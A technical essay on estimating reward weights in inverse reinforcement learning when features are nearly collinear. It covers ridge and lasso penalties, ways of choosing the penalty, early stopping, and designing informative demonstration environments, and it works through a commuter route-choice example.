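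If two features are exact duplicates, the unpenalised loss has zero curvature along their difference, so the shrinkage factor in that direction is also zero. In the city where all traffic moves at 60 km/h, a ridge fit gives minutes and kilometres equal weights whatever the driver's real priorities. The penalised loss has a unique minimum and positive curvature everywhere, so the output looks well behaved even though no data could have determined how to split the weight between the two features.

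### The penalty as a prior and as a tolerance

A ridge estimate is also the most probable weight vector under a normal prior centred on zero. The negative log-likelihood of $n$ trips is $n\hat L/\beta$, so the penalty corresponds to a prior under which each weight is independent and has variance

$$\frac{\beta}{n\lambda}.$$

With λ = 0.05 and 100 trips, the prior variance is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.45. A weight of 1 is then 2.2 standard deviations from zero, and a weight of 1.5 is 3.4, so the penalty seems to reflect a rather strong assumption that weights are small. An analyst who considered weights of about 1 ordinary would use a variance of 1, which corresponds to λ = 0.01.

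The formula also implies that λ should shrink as $1/n$ if the analyst's belief about the weights is fixed. If the analyst keeps λ at 0.05 and collects 10,000 trips from the driver who ignores distance, the estimate still averages (0.95, 0.52), while its standard deviation falls to 0.015.

If the penalty is interpreted as a prior, the posterior covariance of the weights is $(\beta/n)(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$. Each weight then has a posterior standard deviation of 0.27, while the penalised estimate has a standard deviation of 0.15 between samples. The posterior figure is larger because it includes possible bias from the penalty, but it accounts for that bias only to the extent that the prior is reasonable.

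The same penalty also relaxes the requirement that the model reproduce the demonstrated feature averages. At the minimum of the penalised loss,

$$\hat\phi-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\phi(\tau)]=\lambda\theta.$$

With the estimate (0.80, 0.66), the model's averages fall short of the demonstrated averages by 0.040 and 0.033. Both demonstrated averages have a standard error of 0.10, so these gaps are well within the noise. A fit that matches the averages exactly also fits part of that noise, which produces large errors in the weights along a weak direction.

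Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, analyse this connection for models of where a bird species lives, often fitted to a hundred sightings or fewer. Their model has the same exponential form as the one for trips, with map cells in place of routes and environmental variables such as temperature in place of minutes and kilometres. They show that a squared penalty on the weights is equivalent to penalising the squared mismatch in the feature averages. If the model may instead miss each average by up to a fixed tolerance without penalty, the equivalent penalty on the weights is the absolute value of each weight times its tolerance, known as an L1 or lasso penalty.

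*Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) uses such tolerances to learn rewards. Among the trajectory distributions that satisfy them, the method picks the one closest to that of a baseline policy. It sets the tolerances with Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on a feature's range and not on its spread. For the commuter with two routes, whose travel times range over 5 minutes, 100 trips and 95% confidence give a tolerance of 0.61 minutes. This is almost four times the standard error, and it would let the fitted share of motorway trips fall from 88% to 76%.

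A ridge penalty also makes infinite estimates finite, but then the penalty determines the answer. If none of 100 trips uses the underpass that floods, the estimated aversion $w$ satisfies

$$\lambda w=\frac{1}{1+e^{w}}.$$

The estimated aversion to the underpass is 5.2 for λ = 0.001, 3.4 for 0.01 and 2.1 for 0.05. The true value is 4.6. A driver with an aversion of 2.1 would have roughly a 1 in 75,000 chance of avoiding the underpass on all 100 trips, so a penalty of 0.05 gives an estimate that contradicts the data here. The same penalty was a sensible choice for the first driver in the larger city.

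### Why scaling comes before the penalty

Changing a feature's units can change the fitted reward in a penalised fit, whereas in an unpenalised fit it only rescales the weight. For the earlier driver, whose distance savings are uncorrelated with time and carry a weight of 0.5 per kilometre, the average estimate with λ = 0.05 is 0.48 per kilometre. If the analyst records distance in units of 10 km, the curvature falls from 1 to 0.01 and the shrinkage factor from 0.95 to 0.17. The average estimate becomes 0.83 per unit, or 0.08 per kilometre, about a sixth of the previous estimate.

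Hoerl and Kennard avoided this by putting the predictors in correlation form, which gives each the same variance. Dudík and colleagues justify a similar practice for the L1 penalty. They set each feature's tolerance in proportion to its standard deviation divided by $\sqrt n$, which is the same as rescaling the features to unit variance and using one tolerance for all of them.

Scaling the features assumes that the usual variation in each one matters about equally to the demonstrator. For the toll that has a standard deviation of 0.1 euros, rescaling raises the expected squared error from 0.20 to 0.91. With rescaling, the penalty shrinks the toll's weight by only 5%, and the standard error stays close to 1.0 per euro. Without it, the standard error would be 0.17, but the average estimate would be 0.08 per euro instead of the true 0.5. If all the features were amounts of money, leaving them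 in euros would be reasonable.

Rescaling the features can defeat the purpose of the penalty. Suppose the analyst replaces the time and distance savings with their average and difference, which are uncorrelated, and then divides each by its standard deviation. Every eigenvalue of $H$ is now 1, so a penalty of 0.05 shrinks all directions by the same 5%. The total squared error for the first driver falls only to 0.46.

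### Choosing λ

The best penalty depends on the weights the analyst is trying to find. Columbia Public Health's methods guide *Ridge Regression* notes that the penalty can therefore only be estimated from the data, and that there is no consensus on how best to do this. Hoerl and Kennard recommended a plot they called the ridge trace, which shows the coefficient estimates for a range of penalties. The analyst picks a penalty at which the estimates have settled, their signs are plausible, none is unreasonably large and the fit has not become much worse.

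In the running example, these criteria can be misleading. Suppose the trips average (1.50, 1.47), the expected values for the driver who ignores distance. The trace starts at (1.5, 0), reaches (1.25, 0.25) at λ = 0.01 and (0.95, 0.52) at λ = 0.05, and has slowed near (0.75, 0.61) by λ = 0.2. For averages of (1.49, 1.48), which correspond to weights of (1, 0.5), it ends up close by, at (0.70, 0.66). In both cases, the estimates settle because the penalty has removed most of the difference between the two weights. The fit to the first sample barely worsens, with the log-likelihood falling by only 0.64 between λ = 0 and λ = 0.05.

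Requiring plausible signs is no safer. For the driver who likes long routes, the average weight on distance changes from negative to positive at a penalty of about 0.014, and an analyst who expected a positive weight would think the estimate had improved.

The analyst can also choose λ by cross-validation, fitting the weights on some of the trips for several values of λ and keeping the value that best predicts the rest. But this measures the loss in the source environment, where errors along the weak direction barely matter. That loss averages 0.010 without a penalty. With λ = 0.05, it is 0.006 for the driver with weights (1, 0.5) and 0.012 for the driver who ignores distance. In a city where the two savings are uncorrelated, the loss averages 0.25 without the penalty. With it, the loss is 0.06 for the first driver and 0.31 for the second.

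Differences this small are hard to detect with held-out trips. For the driver who ignores distance, the wrong weights (0.95, 0.52) have a higher likelihood than the true weights in 29% of samples of 100 new trips. The average advantage of the true weights reaches twice its standard error only with about 1,250 held-out trips. Cross-validation is a good way to choose a penalty for predicting next month's trips, but it is of little use for recovering the weights because it barely detects errors in the direction that the data constrain least.

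Hoerl and Kennard also suggested a separate penalty for each eigenvector, estimated by replacing $a$ with $\hat a$ in the formula $\beta/(na^2)$. They warned that this estimate tends to be too small, because noise inflates $\hat a^2$. For the first driver, the true component along the weak direction is 0.35 and its standard error is 0.71. The formula gives a penalty of 0.009 if the estimated component is one standard error too high, and an infinite penalty if it is half a standard error too low, because the estimated component is then zero.

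Worst-case theory doesn't settle the choice of λ either. Dudík and colleagues prove a performance guarantee for a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, with a constant that depends on the diameter of the feature space and the maximum length of the weight vector. If each route's pair of savings has length at most 6 and the weight vector has length at most 2, the simplest version of their formula gives λ = 0.6 for 100 trips. The guarantee then limits the excess loss to 2.4, which is too loose to be useful because choosing routes at random loses only 1.12.

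In *Anomalies in the Foundations of Ridge Regression*, Jensen and Ramirez (2008) object that a candidate penalty may not lower the error. They also dispute Hoerl and Kennard's claim that ridge estimates are the best fits among weight vectors of a fixed length. The derivation above doesn't use that claim. The first objection matters more in practice, because analysts often cite the existence of a helpful penalty as if it justified the one they chose.

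### Lasso, merged features and dropped features

The lasso can remove redundant features by setting their weights to exactly zero, but its choice of which feature to keep is unreliable when features are nearly collinear. When two such features both have positive weights, the L1 penalty depends only on the sum of the weights, so it does not shrink their difference, which is the poorly estimated part.

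Without a penalty, the two samples from the driver with weights (1, 0.5) gave estimates of (1.5, 0) and (0.5, 1.0). A lasso with a coefficient of 0.05 gives (1.45, 0) and (0.47, 0.97), which disagree almost as much. Ridge with λ = 0.05 brings the estimates closer together, at (0.95, 0.52) and (0.66, 0.80). Over many samples, the lasso would drop distance in about 17% of cases and time in 3%, although the driver cares about both. The tiny weight on jerk in the roundabout study may be an example of this.

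When two features are exact duplicates, the lasso may have no unique solution, because every split of their total weight into two positive weights has the same penalty. An elastic net adds a small ridge term to the L1 penalty, which makes the solution unique. In the two samples above, an elastic net with a coefficient of 0.05 on each term gives (0.92, 0.49) and (0.64, 0.78), close to the ridge estimates.

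The case for an L1 penalty is stronger when an analyst starts with hundreds of candidate features and expects few to matter. As irrelevant features are added, Dudík and colleagues' guarantee for the L1 penalty worsens with the square root of the logarithm of their number, while the guarantee for a penalty on the weight vector's Euclidean length worsens with the square root of the number itself. They add that the Euclidean penalty may do better in practice than its guarantee suggests. Zero can also be the right default for a weight that the demonstrations can't determine. In a simulated car race, Boularias and colleagues included a feature that equals 1 in every state. Because all their trajectories have the same length, the feature's total never varies, and no demonstrations could determine its weight. An L1 penalty sets this weight to zero, which is its true value.

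It is simpler to merge the two features into one, which forces their weights to be equal. If the features have the same variance, this gives the same result as keeping only the first principal component, the combination along which the data vary most. The analyst can also drop one feature instead. The table gives the expected total squared error of several methods for three drivers, each with weights that add up to 1.5.

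| Method | True weights (1, 0.5) | (1.5, 0) | (2, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.0089 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 1.64 |
| Merging the features | 0.13 | 1.13 | 3.13 |
| Dropping distance | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Requiring both weights to be at least zero | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.62 |

No method is best for all three drivers. Dropping the distance feature works almost perfectly when the driver ignores distance, and merging the features works very well when their weights are similar. However, the three drivers behave so alike in the source city that 100 trips are often too few to tell them apart. The small ridge penalty is the safest alternative because it improves the results somewhat for the first two drivers and worsens them only slightly for the third.

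Hoerl and Kennard disliked dropping predictors because engineers use the fitted equation to decide how to set the controls of an industrial process, and dropping a variable leaves a control with no estimated effect. Keeping the equation as a black box means telling users not to interpret individual coefficients, which Hoerl and Kennard call "a useless caution in practice". Merging reward features causes a similar problem. A merged time-and-distance feature predicts well in the source city, but in a new city where time and distance are less closely correlated, its predictions depend on a trade-off between them that was fixed without any evidence.

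### An elastic net on the steps

*Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025) uses an elastic net to learn costs for robot movements from a single demonstration. Its algorithm repeatedly computes the best trajectory under the current weights, compares it with the demonstration and adjusts the weights. It accepts an adjustment only if the next trajectory comes closer to the demonstration in either its features or its cost.

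The penalty applies to each adjustment of the weights, not to the weights. When the weights already minimise the unpenalised objective, the best adjustment is zero and incurs no penalty, so the ridge part slows the search without changing the solution it approaches. The L1 part can stop a weight from changing when the objective's slope in that weight's direction is very small, but the L1 coefficient was only $10^{-6}$. Any lasting shrinkage must therefore come mainly from the starting value of 0.01 for every weight and from how soon the search stops.

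In the simplest tests by Mehrdad and colleagues, a point moves to a goal around obstacles. Two of the cost features oppose each other, because one draws the point to the goal and the other penalises large values of its position and velocity. A competing method failed to reduce the weight on the second feature, which pulled its trajectories back towards the start. Mehrdad and colleagues also tested their own method with parts removed, using four obstacles. Fitting shortened copies of the trajectories as well as the full ones let some of the resulting trajectories reach the goal. Adding the penalty improved the results further, though some trajectories still hit obstacles. Adding the acceptance rule instead also improved the results. The full method performed best.

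This is evidence that the penalty helps the search, but it doesn't show much about how accurate the weights are. Mehrdad and colleagues knew the true weights and used them to score the learned trajectories, whose costs were 1% to 19% above the optimum in the three point-mass tests. They did not report how far the learned weights were from the true ones. For a simulated robot arm with 37 features, they dropped the penalty and restricted every weight to between 0 and 1. The cost of the arm's trajectory was 14% above the optimum in the original scene and twice the optimum after they moved the goal and the obstacles. The result in the new scene is ambiguous, because the trajectory that was optimal under the true weights hit the obstacles there and the learned one did not.

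### Using what is known about the weights

Restrictions based on knowledge are safer than a general preference for small weights. Mehrdad and colleagues require all cost weights to be non-negative, and an analyst may be equally sure that drivers do not enjoy wasting time. In the running example, this rule cuts the total squared error from 0.51 to 0.36 for the first driver and to 0.26 for the one who ignores distance. It has no effect on samples whose estimates already have the right signs, so much of the uncertainty remains. The rule is false for the driver who likes long routes, and more data would not correct the resulting error.

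Information about one weight can greatly improve the estimate of another. If fuel prices or an earlier study suggest a value for the weight on distance, with a standard deviation of 0.2, combining it with the 100 trips reduces the standard deviation of the weight on time from 0.50 to 0.21, because the trips already determine the sum of the two weights well. An error in the suggested value also affects both estimates. If the value is 0.3 too high, the estimated weight on distance is about 0.26 too high on average, and the weight on time about 0.25 too low.

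The point towards which the penalty pulls the estimate therefore matters, and the usual choice of zero is only a convention. If a previous estimate $\theta_0$ is available, the analyst can penalise $\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ instead, and all the formulas above hold with $a$ as the distance from $\theta_0$ along each direction. More generally, the penalty can be $(\theta-\theta_0)^\top P(\theta-\theta_0)$, where the matrix $P$ is large in the directions the analyst knows something about. If $\theta_0$ comes from another city with different correlations, $P$ can be proportional to that city's information matrix.

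Prior knowledge about the structure of the reward can also narrow the choice of estimate. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) study rewards that may change during a task. If the reward can differ at every step, infinitely many rewards explain the policy, even when it is known exactly. Their algorithm selects one with the fewest changes. It works backwards from the end of the task, extending each interval for as long as one constant reward can explain the policy, then starting a new interval. They prove that this finds the minimum number of changes in polynomial time. When they instead assume that the reward is built from a few unknown features, they minimise the rank of a matrix using convex approximations. Both assumptions help choose among rewards that fit equally well, so they address unidentifiable directions as well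 as weakly identified ones. The choice is correct only if the demonstrator's preferences are that simple.

One can also learn how relevant each feature is from the demonstrations, as Levine, Popovic and Koltun (2011) do in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* while fitting a reward that need not be linear. When features are nearly collinear, however, each one's separate relevance is as hard to estimate as its weight.

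### Early stopping as hidden shrinkage

An analyst who uses no penalty may still get shrunken weights if the optimiser stops early. Gradient descent that starts from zero with step size η reaches, after $t$ steps,

$$\hat a_t=\big(1-(1-\eta h)^t\big)\,\hat a$$

along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $h$, where $\hat a$ is the unpenalised estimate. This is a shrinkage factor much like $h/(h+\lambda)$, with $1/(\eta t)$ in roughly the role of λ.

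In the running example with η = 0.5, a single step recovers 99% of the sum of the weights, but recovering 99% of their difference takes 459 steps. After 33 steps, the search has recovered 28% of the difference, about the same as with a ridge penalty of 0.05.

A loose stopping rule can end the search much sooner. Suppose the sample averages equal the driver's true means, (1.49, 1.48), and the optimiser stops when the length of the gradient falls below 0.01. After two steps it returns (0.755, 0.745), although the exact minimum is at (1, 0.5). Nothing in the output shows that the nearly equal weights come from the stopping rule. A different starting point would give a different answer, because stopping early keeps the difference between the two weights closer to its starting value. An analyst can detect the problem by tightening the tolerance or starting from several points.

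Second-order methods avoid the slow convergence. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012), a paper by Neu and Szepesvári that first appeared in 2007, belongs to this line of work, and Boularias and colleagues describe its approach as a natural gradient method. A natural gradient step multiplies the gradient by the inverse of an information matrix, so that steep and flat directions make equal progress and the features' units no longer matter. If the information matrix is $H$, the search in the running example follows

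$$\hat\theta_t=\big(1-(1-\eta)^t\big)\,\hat\theta.$$

Natural gradient descent with step size η = 1 reaches the minimum in one step. Stopping it early shrinks all the weights by the same factor and leaves their ratios just as unstable. Natural gradients and feature scaling make the minimum easier to reach, but the minimum still varies between samples by as much as the standard error implies. When features are nearly collinear, switching from plain to natural gradients may even make the weights more erratic, because the slow convergence of plain gradients had masked the uncertainty.

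### Rewards learned from comparisons

The same issues arise when people compare two answers from a language model and an analyst fits a linear reward to their choices. Each comparison is a two-way choice, and it adds curvature only along the difference between the two answers' features. Those features often come from the last hidden layer of a pre-trained model and can number in the thousands, so many directions are probably weak. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao analysed the maximum-likelihood fit for equally consistent annotators in 2023. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* extends the model by estimating how each annotator's consistency, the counterpart of an inverse temperature, depends on personal characteristics. It uses the resulting intervals to pick, among several candidate answers, the one with the highest lower confidence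 limit, and shows that the expected shortfall from the best choice falls as $1/\sqrt n$. A ridge penalty gives a bound that, unlike this theory, does not need every eigenvalue to be positive. Multiplying the squared error along each eigenvector by $h+\lambda$ and adding up yields, in the quadratic approximation with β = 1,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta\|_{H+\lambda I}^2\le\frac{d}{n}+\lambda\|\theta\|^2.$$

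The right-hand side of the bound contains no eigenvalue, but the bound limits error along a flat direction only through λ. If λ is of order $1/n$, both terms on the right shrink as comparisons accumulate, but the error allowed along a direction with no curvature does not. Two answers that differ mainly along such a direction remain impossible to rank, however many comparisons of other answers people supply.

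## Collecting demonstrations that separate the features

An analyst who can choose where the demonstrator acts may be able to stabilize the weights with evidence from new demonstrations, rather than with the assumption built into a ridge penalty. Sometimes a few demonstrations are enough.

### Why a few trips can outweigh many

Suppose the driver has the same weights and the same temperature in several environments. The trips are independent, so the loss for all the data is the sum of the losses for each environment, and the second derivatives add up in the same way. With $n_e$ trips from an environment whose information matrix is $H_e$, and with deterministic transitions,

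$$\mathrm{Cov}[\hat\theta]\approx\beta\Big(\sum_e n_eH_e\Big)^{-1}.$$

In the running example, where time and distance savings have a correlation of 0.98, 100 trips provide 198 units of information about the sum of the weights, along (1, 1), and only 2 about their difference, along (1, −1). Another 100 trips in the same city raise these figures to 396 and 4. If we instead add ten trips from a city where the two savings are uncorrelated, we gain 10 units in each direction, for totals of 208 and 12. These ten trips barely change the information about the sum but increase the information about the difference sixfold.

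The total squared error is the sum of the reciprocals, so it falls from 0.505 to 0.25 with the 100 extra trips and to 0.09 with the ten.

| Trips added to the first 100 | Total squared error | Chance that the weight on distance has the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.505 | 16% |
| 100 from the same city | 0.25 | 8% |
| 10 from a city with correlation 0 | 0.09 | 0.9% |
| 10 from a city with correlation −0.9 | 0.05 | 0.1% |

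The analyst would need about 470 more trips in the original city to match the ten uncorrelated ones.

The second city can help even if it is just as ill-conditioned as the first, as long as its weak direction is different. Fifty trips with a feature correlation of 0.98 and fifty with a correlation of −0.98 together provide 100 units of information in every direction, the same as 100 trips in a city where the features are uncorrelated.

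Better-chosen trips also limit the error in the weights from an omitted feature. Leaving out the driver's dislike of traffic lights shifted the two weights by 0.5 each in the original city. If traffic lights are related to the savings in the same way in the uncorrelated city, adding ten trips there cuts the shift to about 0.1.

### Offering a real trade-off

A situation that separates the features provides little information if the driver's choice is almost certain. For example, the commuter with weights of −1 per minute and −0.5 per kilometre had a 58% chance of refusing a detour 3 minutes slower and 3 km longer on all 50 mornings. If the detour is only 1.6 minutes slower and 1.6 km longer, the chance of 50 refusals falls to about 1%. Each morning then provides twice as much information along (6, 5), the direction that the motorway and the town route left undetermined.

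A route that is 5 minutes slower but 10 km shorter trades time for distance at a rate that leaves this commuter indifferent, so each morning is over four times as informative as one with the shorter detour. However, the analyst has to guess that rate. If the commuter's weight on distance were −0.2, they would refuse the trade 95% of the time, and each morning would give less than a fifth as much information. It is therefore sensible to start with trades at several rates.

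Transport researchers face the same problem because longer journeys usually take more time and cost more. In a stated-preference survey, they ask people to choose between hypothetical trips, so they can vary time and cost independently, for example by offering a fast, expensive train and a slow, cheap one. However, people may choose differently when they actually travel.

### Choosing the environments

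Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments in which it observes an agent. They separate ambiguity that no experiment can remove from ambiguity that depends on which experiments were run. The first kind arises because multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it never changes what a perfectly rational agent does. The learner can tell apart any other rewards that fit the behaviour in one environment by observing the agent in another.

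"Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning" assumes that the agent always acts optimally, so each observed policy gives a set of linear inequalities that the reward must satisfy. Observing the agent in a new environment adds more inequalities. The paper shows that if the learner can impose any transition probabilities on a fixed set of states and actions, a logarithmic number of experiments removes all the ambiguity except the reward's units.

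A simple case suggests why a few demonstrations can be enough. A driver who never errs will accept a five-minute delay if it saves more than a certain distance. Each offer set at the midpoint of the possible range for this threshold halves the range, so ten offers narrow it by a factor of 1,024. Choices across many environments can therefore reveal the strength of a preference even when the demonstrator is too consistent to reveal it in one.

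When the learner must choose from a fixed list of environments, Amin and Singh recommend a greedy rule that always picks the most informative environment next. They show that this rule is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

Cao and colleagues found that two environments are typically enough if the agent is soft-optimal, because action probabilities give equations where optimal actions give only inequalities. Let $\pi$ and $\tilde\pi$ be the policies in the two environments, $v$ and $\tilde v$ the unknown value functions, and $\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$ the discount factors. Since the reward is the same in both,

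$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\tilde\pi(a\mid s)}=\tilde v(s)-v(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')\mid s,a]-\tilde\gamma\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}[\tilde v(s')\mid s,a].$$

With 20 states and five actions, this gives 100 equations for 40 unknowns. If the two environments differ enough, the solution fixes the reward up to a constant. But Cao and colleagues warn that its stability depends on how well conditioned the equations are, which they measure by dividing the largest singular value by the second smallest. (The smallest is always zero, because of the constant.)

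Neither result shows how to choose environments when the trips are noisy. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environment where relying on current knowledge of the reward would lose the most performance. For each candidate, their algorithm finds the policy with the smallest average loss over the rewards that are still plausible. The expert then demonstrates in the candidate where that policy's average loss is largest. The algorithm therefore collects no demonstrations to resolve uncertainty that would not affect performance in any environment.

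In one test of this idea, the learner could move obstacles in a maze with three goals and some lava squares, and it received two demonstrations per maze. After three mazes, it had located all three goals and most of the lava. A single fixed maze does not reveal all three goals because the expert visits only the nearest one. Mazes with random obstacles did not reveal all three either.

The results were less clear in simulated control tasks, where using several environments helped more reliably than choosing them carefully. Each method used 50 demonstrations, and scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 100. In unseen versions of a continuous maze, rewards learned from designed environments scored 71, compared with 53 for randomly chosen environments and 52 for a single one. For a swimming robot, the scores were 69, 53 and 44. For a hopping robot and a running one,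 random choice did slightly better than design, by less than the standard errors, and both did much better than a single environment.

### The information-gain rule

The regret rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues has no guarantee on the number of demonstrations, and the number of policies it must compute grows with the square of the number of rounds. Villin and colleagues work with the information matrices directly. In each round, the learner picks one environment from a finite list, observes $m$ trips there and refits the weights to all the data. If $H_k$ is the sum of the information matrices from the first $k$ rounds, the information gain of a candidate environment $P$ is

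$$g_k(P)=\max_v\frac{v^\top H_Pv}{v^\top H_kv},$$

where $v$ ranges over the directions that at least one environment on the list can identify. The rule picks the environment with the largest gain. After 100 trips in the running example, one trip has a gain of 0.01 in the original city, 0.5 in the uncorrelated city and 0.95 in the city with a correlation of −0.9, so the rule would send the driver to the last of these.

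This version of the rule looks only at the direction with the highest ratio. Another version takes all directions into account by maximising

$$\log\frac{\det(H_k+H_P)}{\det H_k}.$$

The determinant is inversely proportional to the squared volume of the confidence ellipsoid, so this version picks the environment that shrinks the ellipsoid most. In the running example, one more trip reduces the ellipse's area by 1% in the original city, 19% in the uncorrelated city and 28% in a city where the correlation is −0.9.

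The matrices depend on the unknown weights, so the learner has to calculate them from its current estimate. A poor estimate can lead it to choose the wrong environment, just as a wrong guess about the commuter's weights leads to an uninformative trade. Villin and colleagues therefore begin with a warm-up in which the learner takes the environments in turn. The warm-up ends once the accumulated information in the weakest identifiable direction passes a threshold, beyond which the matrices at the estimate are within a constant factor of the true ones.

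They prove that, after $n$ rounds, the loss in every environment on the list is at most of order

$$\frac{d_\star\,d}{nm},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of identifiable directions and $d_\star$ the effective dimension. The warm-up must take up no more than half of the rounds, and $m$ must not be too large. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. For taking $p$ environments in turn throughout, their analysis gives $d_\star\,p/(nm)$, so the guarantee for the active rule is better when there are more environments than identifiable directions.

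The proof uses the determinant of the accumulated information. Each round multiplies it by a factor that is large if the chosen environment had a large gain. One round can add only limited curvature, so after $k$ rounds the logarithm of the determinant has grown by at most about $d\log k$, and the average gain per round is therefore at most of order $d\log k/k$. The rule always picks roughly the largest gain, and gains can only fall as information accumulates, so after $k$ rounds no environment has a gain much larger than this bound.

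For an environment outside the list, the bound has a second term, which is proportional to

$$g_\perp(P)\,B_\theta^2.$$

Here $g_\perp(P)$ is the largest curvature of the new environment along directions that no environment on the list identifies, and $B_\theta$ limits the length of the weight vector. Suppose all traffic moves at 60 km/h in every city on the list. The analyst can then learn only the sum of the two weights, and splits it equally between them. In a new city where the savings are uncorrelated, the loss is 0.06 for a driver with weights (1, 0.5) and 1.56 for one with weights (2, −0.5). To reduce either loss, the analyst has to add a city with a different speed.

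The guarantee is far too conservative to use for planning. With the trip length and temperature used in their experiments, the threshold would require at least hundreds of millions of warm-up rounds. They ran 100 rounds in all and treated the warm-up length as a setting to tune.

### Random environments and mazes

In Villin and colleagues' first experiment, a reward learned from a single environment transferred no better than a cloned policy. Each environment had 20 states, five actions and randomly generated deterministic transitions. The learner had ten environments to choose from and observed one 100-step trip in each of 100 rounds. The warm-up, when used, took a third of the rounds. The table gives the worst loss over the 1,000 unseen environments, averaged over 20 repetitions.

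| How the learner chose environments | Worst loss, ten environments about equally different | Worst loss, some similar and some isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain from the first round | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Warm-up, then information gain | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Regret rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Each environment in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| One environment throughout | 0.182 | 0.244 |

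When the environments were about equally different from one another, the active rule chose each about equally often and gained little. When some were similar and others isolated, it spent more trips on the most isolated environment and on those whose rewards transferred well to the others. In this second case, the worst loss over the ten listed environments was about three times as high when the learner took the environments in turn as when it used the active rule from the start.

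The experiment is stronger evidence for the rule than the theorem is. The theorem probably didn't guarantee any advantage over taking turns, because there were 100 weights, one for each combination of state and action, and only ten environments. In the experiment, the worst loss in unseen environments was 0.126 with the determinant and 0.152 with the single worst direction.

The second experiment used mazes of 49 cells, with 100 layouts to choose from. The agent earned a different reward for waiting at each of three goals. When the learner chose mazes by information gain from the first round, it needed 20 trajectories to reach the same loss as it did with 100 when it took the mazes in turn. The theorems do not cover this variant, which has no warm-up. The variant with a warm-up caught up after about 60 trajectories.

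The active rule often chose mazes in which walls cut off all the goals. These mazes are informative, although Kleine Buening and colleagues had written that they are not. A soft-optimal agent that cannot reach a goal wanders evenly through the open cells, which reveals that these cells have equal rewards. In a solvable maze, the agent would soon settle at a goal and leave most cells unvisited. The two rules rate unsolvable mazes differently because every policy has close to zero regret when no goal is reachable, even though what the learner finds out there helps it plan in other mazes.

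When choosing environments sequentially is impractical, the learner can pick them all in advance by calculating the matrices with the weights set to zero. In the random environments, this worked almost as well as adaptive choice, with a worst loss of 0.135 on unseen environments. In the mazes, it did worse than taking them in turn.

### A procedure for the analyst

An analyst with an existing data set can begin by finding the weak directions of its information matrix. In the running example the weak direction is (1, −1), so the analyst needs trips where the faster route is longer. The analyst then lists situations that are practical to arrange, computes the information matrix for each at several plausible weight estimates, such as (1.5, 0) and (0.5, 1.0), and prefers a situation that is informative at all of them.

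The best situation also depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. The determinant is a reasonable default, but for a single combination $c\cdot\theta$, the best situation is the one that most reduces its variance. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar dependence for parameters of human planning, such as how many steps ahead a person looks. In a standard laboratory planning task, no single environment was best for every aim considered.

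Reducing the standard error of the weight on time from 0.50 to 0.20 takes about 530 more trips in the original city, 12 in the uncorrelated city, or six in the city with a correlation of −0.9. After collecting a small batch, the analyst should refit the weights and recompute the matrix, because with more than two features the weakest direction may have changed. Collection can stop when the standard error, or the expected loss in the environment of use, is small enough.

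### When the demonstrator behaves differently

Villin and colleagues tested their method only on small problems with finitely many states, using simulated demonstrators that followed the assumed model exactly, with a temperature the learner knew. They did not test it on problems with a few strongly correlated features.

If the assumed temperature is wrong by the same factor in every environment, only the scale of the weights is wrong. Villin and colleagues show that the extra loss grows with the square of this error and does not shrink with more data. If a driver's true temperature is 0.8 and the assumed temperature is 1, the weights come out 25% too large, which adds 0.04 to the loss in the uncorrelated city.

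A temperature that differs between environments does more harm. Suppose the driver doesn't know the uncorrelated city well and chooses there with a temperature of 2. If the analyst pools ten trips from that city with 100 from the original one and assumes a temperature of 1 throughout, the average estimate is (0.88, 0.59). The driver seems to care about distance two-thirds as much as about time, rather than half as much. This happens because the sum of the weights is estimated almost entirely from the original city and their difference mostly from the uncorrelated one, so the two are estimated on different scales. Fitting a separate temperature for each city removes this bias, but ten trips determine the second temperature poorly, since the standard error of $1/\beta$ would be about 0.3 for a true value of 0.5.

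People may also have different priorities in a situation arranged for them. A driver who knows that researchers are recording an unusual route may take it out of curiosity, or choose what seems sensible instead of what is convenient. In the pooled data, the ten added trips determine 83% of the estimated difference between the weights, so the estimate would mostly reflect the driver's behaviour in the study. The original 100 trips would provide little check on it, because their own estimate of the difference has a standard error of 1.0. Roadworks, a new toll or a change in speed limits can separate time from distance on trips the driver would have made anyway. An analyst who finds such a change in existing records at least avoids the effects of a contrived choice.
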